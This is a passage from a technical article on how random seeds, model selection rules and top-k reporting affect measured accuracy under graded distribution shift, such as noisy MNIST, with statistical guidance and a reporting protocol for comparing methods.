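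With a CLIP vision transformer trained on pairs of squiggles, four seeds gave nearly 100% accuracy on all three test sets, and the fifth gave much lower accuracy. With a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on handwritten characters, three seeds gave over 80%, and the other two did much worse. These were the two best combinations of network and training set, and the only ones with such a gap between seeds on all three test sets.

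Moving one curve slightly sideways can't easily produce two separate clusters. More likely, some runs learned a general rule for comparing objects and others learned one that works only for the training objects. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the training images, because the networks started from the same pre-trained weights. But the researchers also added a new final layer, and its initial weights may have contributed too if they were random.

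### When the seed hardly matters

In other experiments, described in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) found that changing the seed had a negligible effect on the results even under shift. They fine-tuned 100 pre-trained networks on several datasets. For one of these, PACS, which shows seven classes of object as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, they held out the art images for testing and repeated the experiments with three seeds.

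The seed effect may be negligible partly because the networks differed so much in accuracy. On PACS, the best network reached 96.7%, compared with 88.1% for a ResNet-50 baseline. A seed effect of half a point would hardly change that comparison, but it could change which of two nearly equal networks scores higher.

Starting from the same pre-trained weights might also help keep runs similar, but Tartaglini and colleagues' clusters show that it is not enough. Training images that cover the shift may help more. When Li and colleagues fitted the final layer of CLIP's vision transformer to D0 through D4 instead of only D0 and D1, the ± figure at D4 fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points. With the wider training set, the figure was at most 0.9 points at every degree, although accuracy still fell by almost 16 points per degree at its steepest. This is consistent with underspecification, because the added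 noisy digits rule out solutions that work only on cleaner ones. Three runs per setting are too few to measure the improvement well.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed to estimate a mean depends on the spread. If single runs have a spread of σ, the mean of R independent runs typically misses the true mean by about σ/√R. Reducing that error to a chosen size e therefore takes

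R = (σ/e)²

runs. For an error of 1 point, one run is enough when the spread is 0.2 points, as on CIFAR-10. A spread of 5.6 points, as at D4 in the CLIP example, requires 32 runs, and the 14.6 points of the ERM models at D6 would require 214. Estimating the difference between two equally variable methods with the same precision takes twice as many runs of each. A pilot at the steepest part of the curve is therefore a better guide to the number of runs than a pilot on clean images.

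Extra training runs don't remove all the sampling error, because some photographs are hard for every run, and a test set with too many of them lowers every score. With 750 test images, the money for a hundredth run might be better spent on more photographs.

Estimating the spread itself takes more runs than people often expect. For bell-shaped scores, the relative error of a measured standard deviation is roughly 1/√(2(R − 1)), or 50% with three runs, 24% with ten and 10% with 51. The table shows what this means for a measured spread of 5.6 points:

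| Runs | Typical error of the mean (points) | 95% range for the true spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.9 to 35 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.4 to 16 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.9 to 10 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 4.3 to 8.2 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 4.7 to 7.0 |

Three training runs can show that the spread in accuracy is probably not tiny, but not whether it is moderate or very large. About 20 runs give a usable estimate, and measuring the spread to within 10% takes about 50.

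These figures don't apply when the scores form two clusters, because a few runs may all fall into the same cluster. If one run in five fails badly, there is a 51% chance of seeing no failures in three runs and a 33% chance of seeing none in five. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

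## Reporting only the best few models

Failed training runs make a plain mean hard to interpret. Suppose 17 of 20 runs score 90% and the other three stay at chance, which is 10%. The mean is 78%, which is not close to any run's score. To describe what a method achieves when training works, researchers often report a top-k average instead. They rank the trained models by some criterion and average the accuracy of the best k. In this example the top-three average is 90%. It would also be 90% if 17 runs had failed and only three had worked, so a top-k average should be reported with the failure rate.

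Averaging several models makes the result depend less on one lucky run. Suppose the accuracies of 20 runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Across many repeats of the whole experiment, the best run's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the average of the best three would have a standard deviation of just under 4 points.

### Which images decide the ranking

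A selection rule specifies the criterion and the images used to rank the models. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines three rules for DomainBed, the software it introduces for comparing domain generalisation methods. The paper calls each distribution a domain, so each degree of shift in a graded shift family is a domain.

- Training-domain validation sets aside part of each training domain, pools these images, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them.
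- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains one model per training domain with the same hyperparameters, each time leaving that domain out, and tests each model on the domain it did not see. The hyperparameters with the best average are then used to train a final model on all the domains.
- Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the test distribution itself.

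Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, because nobody is supposed to have test-domain images before deployment. They still report its results, but they limit each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain, one for each choice of hyperparameters, and evaluate only the final state of each model. The results can still be too optimistic because selection uses test images, or too pessimistic because 20 choices may miss good hyperparameters.

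Li and colleagues use two other rules for noisy digits: best accuracy at D4 for the comparison of D4, D5 and D6 described earlier, and worst-degree accuracy for their full accuracy curves. The rules require different information from a developer who trains on D0 and D1:

| Selection rule | Labelled images needed | When the choice works well |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | more of D0 and D1 | models that do better on D0 and D1 also do better under the new shift |
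| Leave-one-domain-out | D0 and D1 only | the new shift resembles the step between D0 and D1 |
| Test-domain validation | the degree met in use | always, given enough images |
| Best accuracy at D4 | D4 | models keep their order beyond D4 |
| Worst-degree accuracy | every degree, or the one known to be worst | the worst case matters most |

Choosing the best models by their accuracy at D4 is oracle selection for the accuracy reported at D4, but not for the accuracies at D5 and D6. The D5 and D6 accuracies show how the chosen models would perform for a developer who had some D4 images and then encountered stronger noise.

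Worst-degree selection requires images from the worst degree, so a developer with no images beyond D1 could not rank models by their accuracy at D10. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) discusses a similar rule that picks models by accuracy on their worst group of images. Applying that rule requires knowing which group each image belongs to, so the paper argues that it should count as oracle selection, at least for methods presented as not needing group labels.

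### How much the rule matters

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied all three of their rules to the same searches, with 20 hyperparameter choices for each method and test domain. The table gives the average accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) over all seven of their datasets, and over the six other than Colored MNIST, where the relation between images and labels changes between domains (concept shift).

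| Selection rule | Seven datasets (%) | Without Colored MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 70.7 |

Most of the 5-point gap between the lowest and highest averages comes from one dataset. Without that dataset, oracle selection beats training-domain validation by only 1.2 points, mostly because of a 5.5-point gain on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs.

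The selection rule can also change which method looks better. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain, trails ERM by 1.0 points under training-domain validation and leads it by 0.3 under oracle selection. That lead depends on Colored MNIST, as ERM stays ahead by almost 2 points over the other six datasets. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same rule for both methods. Comparisons within Li and colleagues' paper need the same care, because it reports some ERM results for models chosen at D4, some for models chosen by worst-degree accuracy, and some for all 20 runs without selection.

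Researchers disagree about how well training-domain validation works. Naganuma and colleagues found that this method could pick a model with nearly the best OOD accuracy from their 100 pre-trained networks, once ID accuracy was high enough. But *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, often did badly on the test domain despite high validation accuracy. The paper attributes this to misleading patterns that the validation images share with the training images.

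Both findings can be right, because the studies compared different kinds of candidates. Naganuma and colleagues compared networks of very different quality, so even a rough measure could separate good from bad. But runs of one training method are often almost tied on unshifted images. Li and colleagues set aside 20% of the 60,000 training digits, or 12,000, for validation. At 98.5% accuracy, the standard error on that many digits is about 0.11 points, so two models 0.1 points apart are practically tied, although their accuracies at D6 could differ by 20 points.

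### The best three of 20

Choosing models by their accuracy at one degree raises the reported accuracy there, even if every score is measured perfectly. Suppose the runs have mean accuracy μ and standard deviation σ at the degree used for choosing. If accuracies are normally distributed, the expected top-k average is

μ + c · σ,

where c is the average height of the best k runs, in standard deviations above the mean. With 20 runs, the best three are expected to lie 1.87, 1.41 and 1.13 standard deviations above the mean, so c is about 1.47. If μ is 50% and σ is 10 points, the top-three average is about 64.7%.

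Now suppose the same models are tested at another degree, where the mean is μ′, the standard deviation is σ′, and accuracy has a correlation of ρ with accuracy at the first degree. A run that was one standard deviation above the mean is expected to be only ρ standard deviations above it now. The expected average of the chosen models is therefore

μ′ + ρ · c · σ′.

If the mean is again 50%, the standard deviation 10 points and the correlation 0.5, the three models average about 57.3%. They seem to have lost 7 points, although the average run has lost nothing. This is regression to the mean, which happens because part of what made the three models best at the first degree of shift does not carry over to the second.

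A larger search increases both figures:

| Number of runs | c for the best three | At the degree used for choosing (%) | At the other degree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| 20 | 1.47 | 64.7 | 57.3 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 72.0 | 61.0 |

A method that gets 100 runs would score about 7 points higher than an identical method that gets 20. The apparent loss between the two degrees of shift also grows with the number of runs, from about 3 points with five runs to 11 with 100.

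Even with equal numbers of runs, the comparison isn't completely fair, because a top-k average is also higher for methods whose results vary more. A method with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points would have a top-three average of 57.3% after 20 runs, compared with 64.7% for the method above. In Li and colleagues' comparison, many of the domain generalisation methods had extra hyperparameters to search and ERM did not, so some of those methods' lead over ERM at D4 could come from the wider search. A developer could benefit from that search too, but only with labelled D4 images to identify the best settings.

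Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits, to check whether one method had beaten another only because of a lucky search. Repetition shows how much luck affects the result, but the c · σ term still raises the expected score in every repetition.

### The fall from D4 to D5

Subtracting the two formulas separates the fall of the chosen models into a part shared by all runs and a part due to selection:

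fall = (μ − μ′) + c · (σ − ρσ′).

On the small network, Li and colleagues' three best ERM models fell from 77.8% at D4 to 47.7% at D5. The standard deviation of the three scores at D4 was 2.8 points. The top three of 20 draws from a normal distribution typically have a standard deviation of about 0.45σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the whole distribution. So σ for all 20 runs may have been about 6 points, and picking the best three may have raised the D4 figure by about 9 points.

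The average ERM run would then have scored about 69% at D4. It probably scored no more than 47.7% at D5, since models that do well at D4 are unlikely to be worse than average at D5. Selection therefore can't explain at least 21 points of the fall. With ResNet-50, the three ERM models' scores at D4 had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so selection would account for only about 1 point of their 13-point fall. These estimates are rough, because they assume normal distributions and take the spread from three models.

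Selection can even make the fall look smaller. If σ is 3 points at D4 and σ′ is 12 at D5, with a correlation of 0.5, the last term of the formula is 1.47 × (3 − 6), or about −4.4 points. The chosen models would fall 4.4 points less than the average run. They would be half as many standard deviations above average at D5 as at D4, but each standard deviation would be four times as large. Accuracy often varies more between runs on the steep part of a curve, so choosing at D4 doesn't necessarily exaggerate the loss.

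Selecting the best runs also narrows their spread, mostly at the degree used to select them. If all 20 runs have a standard deviation of 10 points at both degrees and the correlation is 0.5, the best three at the first degree typically have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points there and 9 at the second. Even with no correlation, the standard deviation would only slightly more than double between the two degrees. For the ERM models with ResNet-50, it grew about 18-fold from D4 to D5, so most of that increase probably reflects real differences that appear under stronger noise.

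The effect of selection may be larger in Li and colleagues' pooled comparison of more than 400 small networks. If scores were normally distributed, the best three of 400 would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.47 for the best three of 20. The pool mixes many methods, so its scores may be far from normally distributed, but the top three at D4 are certainly less typical of their pool than the top three of 20 runs are of theirs.

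Reporting the mean of all 20 runs at D4, D5 and D6 would show the shared fall directly. If the goal is to describe the best achievable accuracy, a new top three could be chosen at each degree. The difference between the top-three averages would then not depend on how well the ranking carries over from one degree to the next, but it would still change if the spread of accuracy across runs changed.

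### Lucky on these images, or better than the other runs

A model can score high in a search because it is better or because it happens to suit the test images. Only the second advantage disappears on new images from the same distribution.

With 10,000 test images, the second kind is small. At an accuracy of 77.8%, a model's sampling error is at most about 0.4 points. If all 20 runs were equally good, picking the best three would overstate their accuracy by at most 0.6 points (1.47 × 0.4). When runs really differ, the overstatement is smaller still, because real differences mostly determine the ranking. It is

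c · σ_noise² / √(σ_real² + σ_noise²),

which is about 0.04 points for a real spread of 6 points and a sampling error of 0.4. The 9 points that selection may have added to the ERM result at D4 would therefore be almost entirely real, in the sense that the same three models would do about as well on new digits with D4 noise.

One could check this by choosing the models on half of the digits and measuring their accuracy on the other half. Testing the same models at D5 would not be enough, because the D5 images come from the same originals, and a model that happens to suit those digits may also suit them at D5. DomainBed splits each domain's images into a smaller part for choosing models and a larger part for training and final evaluation.

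Using separate images doesn't make the best runs typical. In the example with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, someone who trains one model has about a 7% chance of reaching the published 64.7%. Someone who trains 20 models and picks the best using labelled images at the right degree of shift can expect about 68.7%. If they have to pick by validation accuracy on unshifted images, and its correlation with accuracy under shift is 0.1, they can expect 51.9%. A top-three average can therefore be accurate for those three models but still be a poor forecast for someone who repeats the training.

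### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

Jordan tested whether good runs stay good on new images. He split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images and compared the accuracy of his 60,000 networks on each. Some networks scored more than half a point above average on the full test set. But the top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Assuming normally distributed scores, they would have been about 0.26 points better than average on the first half, which was used to choose them. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

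After short training, the networks did differ in quality, so their accuracies on the two halves were strongly correlated. Jordan found a similar contrast between two sizes of BERT, a language model, when he trained each 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The estimated true spread was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, so repeating the training and keeping the best result would be nearly useless for the smaller model but worthwhile for the larger one.

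Jordan's ImageNet networks also differed in their true accuracy on sketches, so a seed that does well on some sketches is more likely to do well on new sketches. But this advantage mostly does not extend to other shifts. By the formula above, the r² of 0.14 between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R means the best seeds on one set would keep about 37% (√0.14) of their lead on the other, measured in standard deviations. For the remaining pairs of test sets, they would keep less than 10%.

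Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated the split-half test for a different property, certified robustness. A classifier is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel alters its answer. Certification covers the worst possible small change (an adversarial perturbation), whereas a graded shift family tests changes such as random noise at increasing strength. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars, then tried to certify each network on 100 images.

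The MNIST networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training once test accuracy reached 99.4%. Yet the share of images certified at ε = 0.007 varied widely between networks, with a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Networks with more certified images among the first 50 also tended to have more among the other 50, with a correlation of at least 96.6% across three values of ε. For the Mars networks, this correlation ranged from 31.1% to 83.4% across six values of ε.

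The weak correlation on Mars images is too uncertain to show that good seeds are mostly lucky there. With ten networks, a 95% interval around 31.1% runs from about −40% to 79%. Each half also has only 50 images, so sampling error could be as much as 6.9 points, while the networks' certified shares at that value of ε had a standard deviation of 5.9 points over all 100 images. Fifty images may be too few to rank networks that differ so little, though they were enough for the MNIST networks, which differed much more.

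Le and Cao advise against picking the seed with the best certified result. They argue that this treats the seed as a hyperparameter tuned after the test, and that the advantage may not carry over to new images. Their objection is sound for comparing training methods, since the best of ten runs doesn't represent the method. It is less convincing for choosing one MNIST network to use, because their results suggest that the best network on the first 50 images would also be among the best on the next 50.

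## Averages of runs that differ widely

Li and colleagues print a second number, after a plus-or-minus sign, beside each of their top-three averages. For CAD with ResNet-50 at D4, the entry is 78.8 ± 19.6. The table's caption doesn't define the sign, which can stand for any of three quantities:

- The standard deviation, s, describes single runs. Extra runs measure it better but don't make it smaller.
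- The standard error, s/√R for R independent runs, describes their mean. It shrinks as R grows.
- A confidence interval is a range around the mean. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, explain that if researchers repeated an experiment many times and built a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

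For bell-shaped scores, a 95% interval extends t · s/√R on each side of the mean. The multiplier t is 4.30 for three runs, 2.09 for 20, and close to 1.96 for a very large number of runs. The multiplier is so large for three runs because three scores give a poor estimate of s.

The meaning of the sign makes a large difference to the CAD entry:

| If 19.6 is the | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval, each way | Third-best run |
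|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard deviation | 19.6 | 11.3 | 48.7 | 56% to 61% |
| standard error | 33.9 | 19.6 | 84.3 | about 40% |
| half-width of a 95% interval | 7.9 | 4.6 | 19.6 | 70% to 74% |

The last column follows from the 100% limit on accuracy. On the first reading, the squared distances of the three scores from their mean add up to 2 × 19.6², or about 768. The best run can be at most 21.2 points above the mean, so the other two must account for the rest of that sum. The scores could be 100%, 75% and 61%, or 90%, 90% and 56%, or something in between.

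The standard-error reading is unlikely because it implies a standard deviation of 33.9 points, close to the maximum of 36.7 for three accuracies with this mean. The third reading is arithmetically possible, but a plain standard deviation is the more usual meaning.

If the reported spread is a standard deviation, the third-best CAD run scored at most about 61%. The other 17 runs ranked below it at D4, so at least 18 of the 20 scored about 61% or less, well below the published average of 78.8%.

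The 95% interval on this reading runs from 30% to 127%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the formula gives a higher upper end because it assumes a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. Even cut off at 100%, the interval includes almost every accuracy from poor to perfect.

### Which rankings survive

GroupDRO with ResNet-50 at D5 has an entry of 53.1 ± 17.7. Its 95% interval runs from 9% to 97%, or from chance to nearly perfect. But intervals for two methods can overlap even when the difference between them is clear, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference itself. For three runs of each method, it is

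difference ± t · √(s_A²/3 + s_B²/3),

where t lies between 2.78 and 4.30, depending on how unequal the two standard deviations are (Welch's method).

Spectral decoupling (SD) scored 92.4 ± 2.1 at D5. It leads GroupDRO by 39 points, but the interval around that difference extends about 43 points each way, so it includes zero. This test can't distinguish GroupDRO from any of the other eight methods.

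The test may be too conservative here. The GroupDRO runs have a mean of 53.1% and a standard deviation of 17.7 points, so none of them can have scored above 74%. No spectral decoupling run can have scored below 89%, so all three scored higher than all three GroupDRO runs. If the methods were equally good, all of one method's runs would score higher than all of the other's one time in ten, so this is fair but not conclusive evidence for spectral decoupling.

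Of the 36 pairs of methods with ResNet-50 at D5, nine have an interval that excludes zero. Eight of those nine involve either spectral decoupling, which did best, or VREx, which did worst, so the order of the methods between them is mostly unsettled. With 36 comparisons, one or two intervals would probably exclude zero by chance even if all the methods were equal.

The differences between some pairs of methods are more certain with the small network. Mixup leads CAD by 10.6 ± 8.4 points at D6. CAD leads by only 0.9 ± 2.2 points at D4, so the order of the two methods may not have changed between D4 and D6.

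### Intervals for selected models

These intervals are calculated as if the three runs were independent draws from one distribution, but they are the best three of 20. Selecting them this way raises their average and makes their scores dependent on each other, because the third-best score can't be higher than the second.

The standard error is usually too small when runs are selected by their scores. In the earlier example, the best three of 20 runs typically had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which gives a standard error of 2.6, but their average varied by almost 4 points between repeats of the search. The multiplier of 4.30 widens the interval, but it was derived for unselected scores, so we don't know how often the interval would contain the true value. The problem is less direct at D5 and D6 because Li and colleagues chose the models at D4.

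Some researchers defend the extreme case, reporting only the best of N runs, because a user might also train N models and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues reply that this whole procedure is then the method under test, and that N runs provide only one observation of it. By the same reasoning, Li and colleagues' 20 CAD runs provide one observation of a top-three average. Measuring the standard error of that average directly would require several searches of 20 runs each.

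### A mean that describes no run

Suppose that of 20 runs of method A at one degree of shift, 12 have 90% accuracy and eight have 30%. Their mean is 66%, 24 points from the nearest run. The standard deviation is 30 points, and the 95% interval for the mean is 52% to 80%. This interval is a reasonable estimate of the mean, but none of the runs fall inside it.

Now suppose that all 20 runs of method B score 80%. The better method depends on the summary:

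| Summary | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 66% | 80% | B |
| Median | 90% | 80% | A |
| Interquartile mean | 72% | 80% | B |
| 10th percentile | 30% | 80% | B |
| Share of runs at 75% or more | 60% | 100% | B |
| Share of runs at 85% or more | 60% | 0% | A |
| Wins when runs are paired | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | A |

The median hides the failures because fewer than half the runs failed. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, often in video games, because a few games with very high scores can dominate an ordinary mean. This is less of a danger for image classifiers, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Dropping the bottom quarter would discard five of method A's eight failures, which a user would want to know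 about.

### Better reports and what they cost

Plotting every run's accuracy curve shows clusters, crossings and failed runs. This needs no extra training, but it takes up space on the page. Twenty thin lines are readable in one panel if they all come from one method, so a comparison of nine methods needs a separate panel for each.

Quantiles summarise the same plot in a few numbers. The median and the 10th percentile would show method A's problem. Extreme quantiles need many runs, since the 10th percentile of 20 scores depends on the two or three lowest.

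The share of runs above a required accuracy estimates how likely a new run is to meet that requirement, and one extreme run among 20 can change the share by at most 5 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues plot the share for every possible threshold, so they don't have to choose one. The share is imprecise when there are few runs. If 12 of 20 runs pass, the 95% interval for the true share is 39% to 78%.

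Paired differences on the same images make it easier to detect one classifier's lead over another, as well as a drop in accuracy between degrees of shift. If only the first classifier is right on 60 of 750 bird photographs and only the second is right on another 38, the first leads by 2.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3 points. If each classifier were tested on a separate set of 750 photographs and accuracy were about 60%, the standard error would be 2.5 points. When all models are tested on the same images, as with Li and colleagues' test sets, pairing only requires the experimenter to save which images each model got right. Pairing reduces the noise from the choice of images but not the variation between training runs.

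Runs can also be paired by training two methods on the same random splits of the data and counting how often the first one wins, as Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) do in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They conclude that the first method is better if the 95% interval for its share of wins lies entirely above 50% and reaches above 75%. For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, a 75% share corresponds to a lead of about one standard deviation.

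They simulated this rule using the variation they had measured on five tasks, including CIFAR-10. It gave false alarms about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements. Comparing single runs gave false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Comparing averages of 50 runs missed about 90%, mainly because that rule required a lead at least as large as a typical published improvement. A threshold based on the measured spread, as in a t-test, would have done better.

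The share of pairs a method wins doesn't reflect the size of its wins and losses. Method A beats method B in 60% of pairs, but its mean is 14 points lower. The share therefore needs to appear beside the difference in means.

Agarwal and colleagues would report the size of the difference with an interval instead of using a yes-or-no significance test. This suits a research paper better, because readers may differ in how large a difference they need. A fixed rule like Bouthillier and colleagues' is useful when someone has to choose one method.

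### Resampling three runs

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in an average of R runs by drawing R runs at random from them with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It averages the drawn runs and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages forms a 95% interval. The method doesn't assume that the runs follow a bell curve, and it works for almost any summary statistic.

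With only three runs, the bootstrap has too few distinct resamples. There are 27 equally likely ordered draws, and one of them picks the lowest run three times. That draw has a probability of 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval starts exactly at the lowest run. By the same argument, it ends at the highest.

For a symmetric distribution, all three runs fall above the true mean one time in eight and below it one time in eight, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. The interval may have almost no width if all three runs come from the same cluster, which would happen 28% of the time for method A.

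Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained game-playing programs many times. For the mean score on a single game, bootstrap intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs to contain the true mean close to 95% of the time, and for many games 30 runs were still too few. When they combined 26 games and resampled the runs separately for each game, five to ten runs per game were enough.

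Treating each degree of shift as a separate task doesn't add independent runs, because the same trained models are tested at every degree. Testing 20 models at 11 degrees still gives only 20 independent runs. The bootstrap therefore has to resample models, keeping each model's accuracies at all degrees together. To include the sampling error of the test set, it also has to resample the images, using the same resampled images for every model and degree.

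### Runs that share a search

Runs are not fully independent if they share the result of one hyperparameter search. A search may settle on a learning rate that suits one split of the data and does worse on most others, and every later run then inherits it. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the mean in such cases as

s²/R + ((R − 1)/R) · ρ · s²,

where ρ is the average correlation between runs. If s is 5 points and ρ is 0.2, the standard error with 20 runs is 2.4 points, while the usual formula gives 1.1. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave an error of 2.2.

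Varying as much as possible between runs makes their average more reliable. Bouthillier and colleagues compared up to 100 runs that shared one hyperparameter search with runs that each had their own. When only the initial weights varied, the average of the runs sharing a search was never much better than the average of two runs with separate searches. When everything except the search varied, it was as good as the average of between two and 100 runs with separate searches, depending on the task. A hundred runs sharing one search took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 with separate searches. The test data were unshifted, so the benefit could be different under strong noise.

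### When only one run is affordable

Many researchers can't train a large model 20 times. In reinforcement learning, even five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor. Needing that much computing is a good reason to do only one run, but one run still can't show how much results vary between runs.

One training run is enough to support claims about the model it produced, including a precise comparison with another trained model on the same images. Bouthillier and colleagues note that when models come ready-made, for example through a paid online service, the test data are the only remaining source of variation. One run is enough for a buyer, who will use that model and not a retrained copy.

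Showing that one training method is better than another requires some knowledge of the spread between runs. If single runs have a true standard deviation of 0.26 points, as Jordan estimated for ImageNet networks on sketches, two single runs of the same method typically differ by about 0.4 points. A 3-point lead would then be convincing, provided both methods have a similar spread. If the standard deviation is 5.6 points, as in the CLIP example at D4, the typical difference is 8 points and a 3-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better.

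For two-class problems, Jordan derives a way to estimate part of the spread from the error rate alone. If an image that a given share of runs puts in a class has the same chance of belonging to it, the variance between runs on n test images is about

error rate / (2n),

plus any real differences in quality. At 10% error on 10,000 images, this gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points. The formula closely matched the measured spread on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10. Under shift, it is at best a rough minimum, because real differences between runs can be much larger and the assumption about shares may fail.

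Even with large models, an experimenter can often keep the pre-trained weights and repeat only the final training stage, or repeat a smaller version of the whole experiment. Neither method measures the full spread of the large model's results, but either can show that a result is fragile. Publishing whether the model classified each image correctly also lets other groups combine their single runs.

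### A protocol for one graded family

Suppose an experimenter wants to compare methods A and B on NoisyMNIST, training on D0 and D1. The following plan uses 20 runs of each:

1. Before testing, write down the main degree of interest (here D4), the required accuracy (75%), the selection rule and the number of runs.
2. Set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 test digits for choosing models. Keep the other 8,000 for the reported results, with the same digits at every degree.
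3. Give both methods the same hyperparameter search budget. Run a separate search for each run if possible, or state that all runs share one.
4. Train 20 pairs of models. Change the initial weights, data order, training split and training noise from pair to pair, and give both models in a pair the same split and noise.
5. Test every model at D0 to D10 and save each answer as right or wrong. This makes 1.76 million answers per method, which fit in about 220 kilobytes.
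6. Plot all 20 curves for each method. At each degree, give the mean, the standard deviation (labelled as such), the median, the 10th percentile and the share of runs at 75% or more.
7. Resample the pairs of runs and the images together, and give a 95% interval for the difference in means at D4. Label the other degrees as secondary.
8. Report any top-three average separately, with the number of runs behind it and the images used for choosing.

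Li and colleagues trained 20 models per method for their comparison, so a study of that size could produce most of this report without training more models.

If the methods scored as in the two-cluster example, the report for D4 would list means of 66% for A and 80% for B. The interval for B's lead would be about 2 to 26 points from resampling, or −0.1 to 28.1 from the t formula, so even with 20 runs the difference in means would be close to the borderline of statistical significance. The report would also show that eight of A's 20 runs scored below 75% (a 95% interval of 22% to 61% for the true failure rate), while none of B's did. B is the better choice for a developer with no labelled D4 images. A developer who can train A three times and use labelled D4 images to pick the best run has a 94% chance of getting a model that scores 90%.
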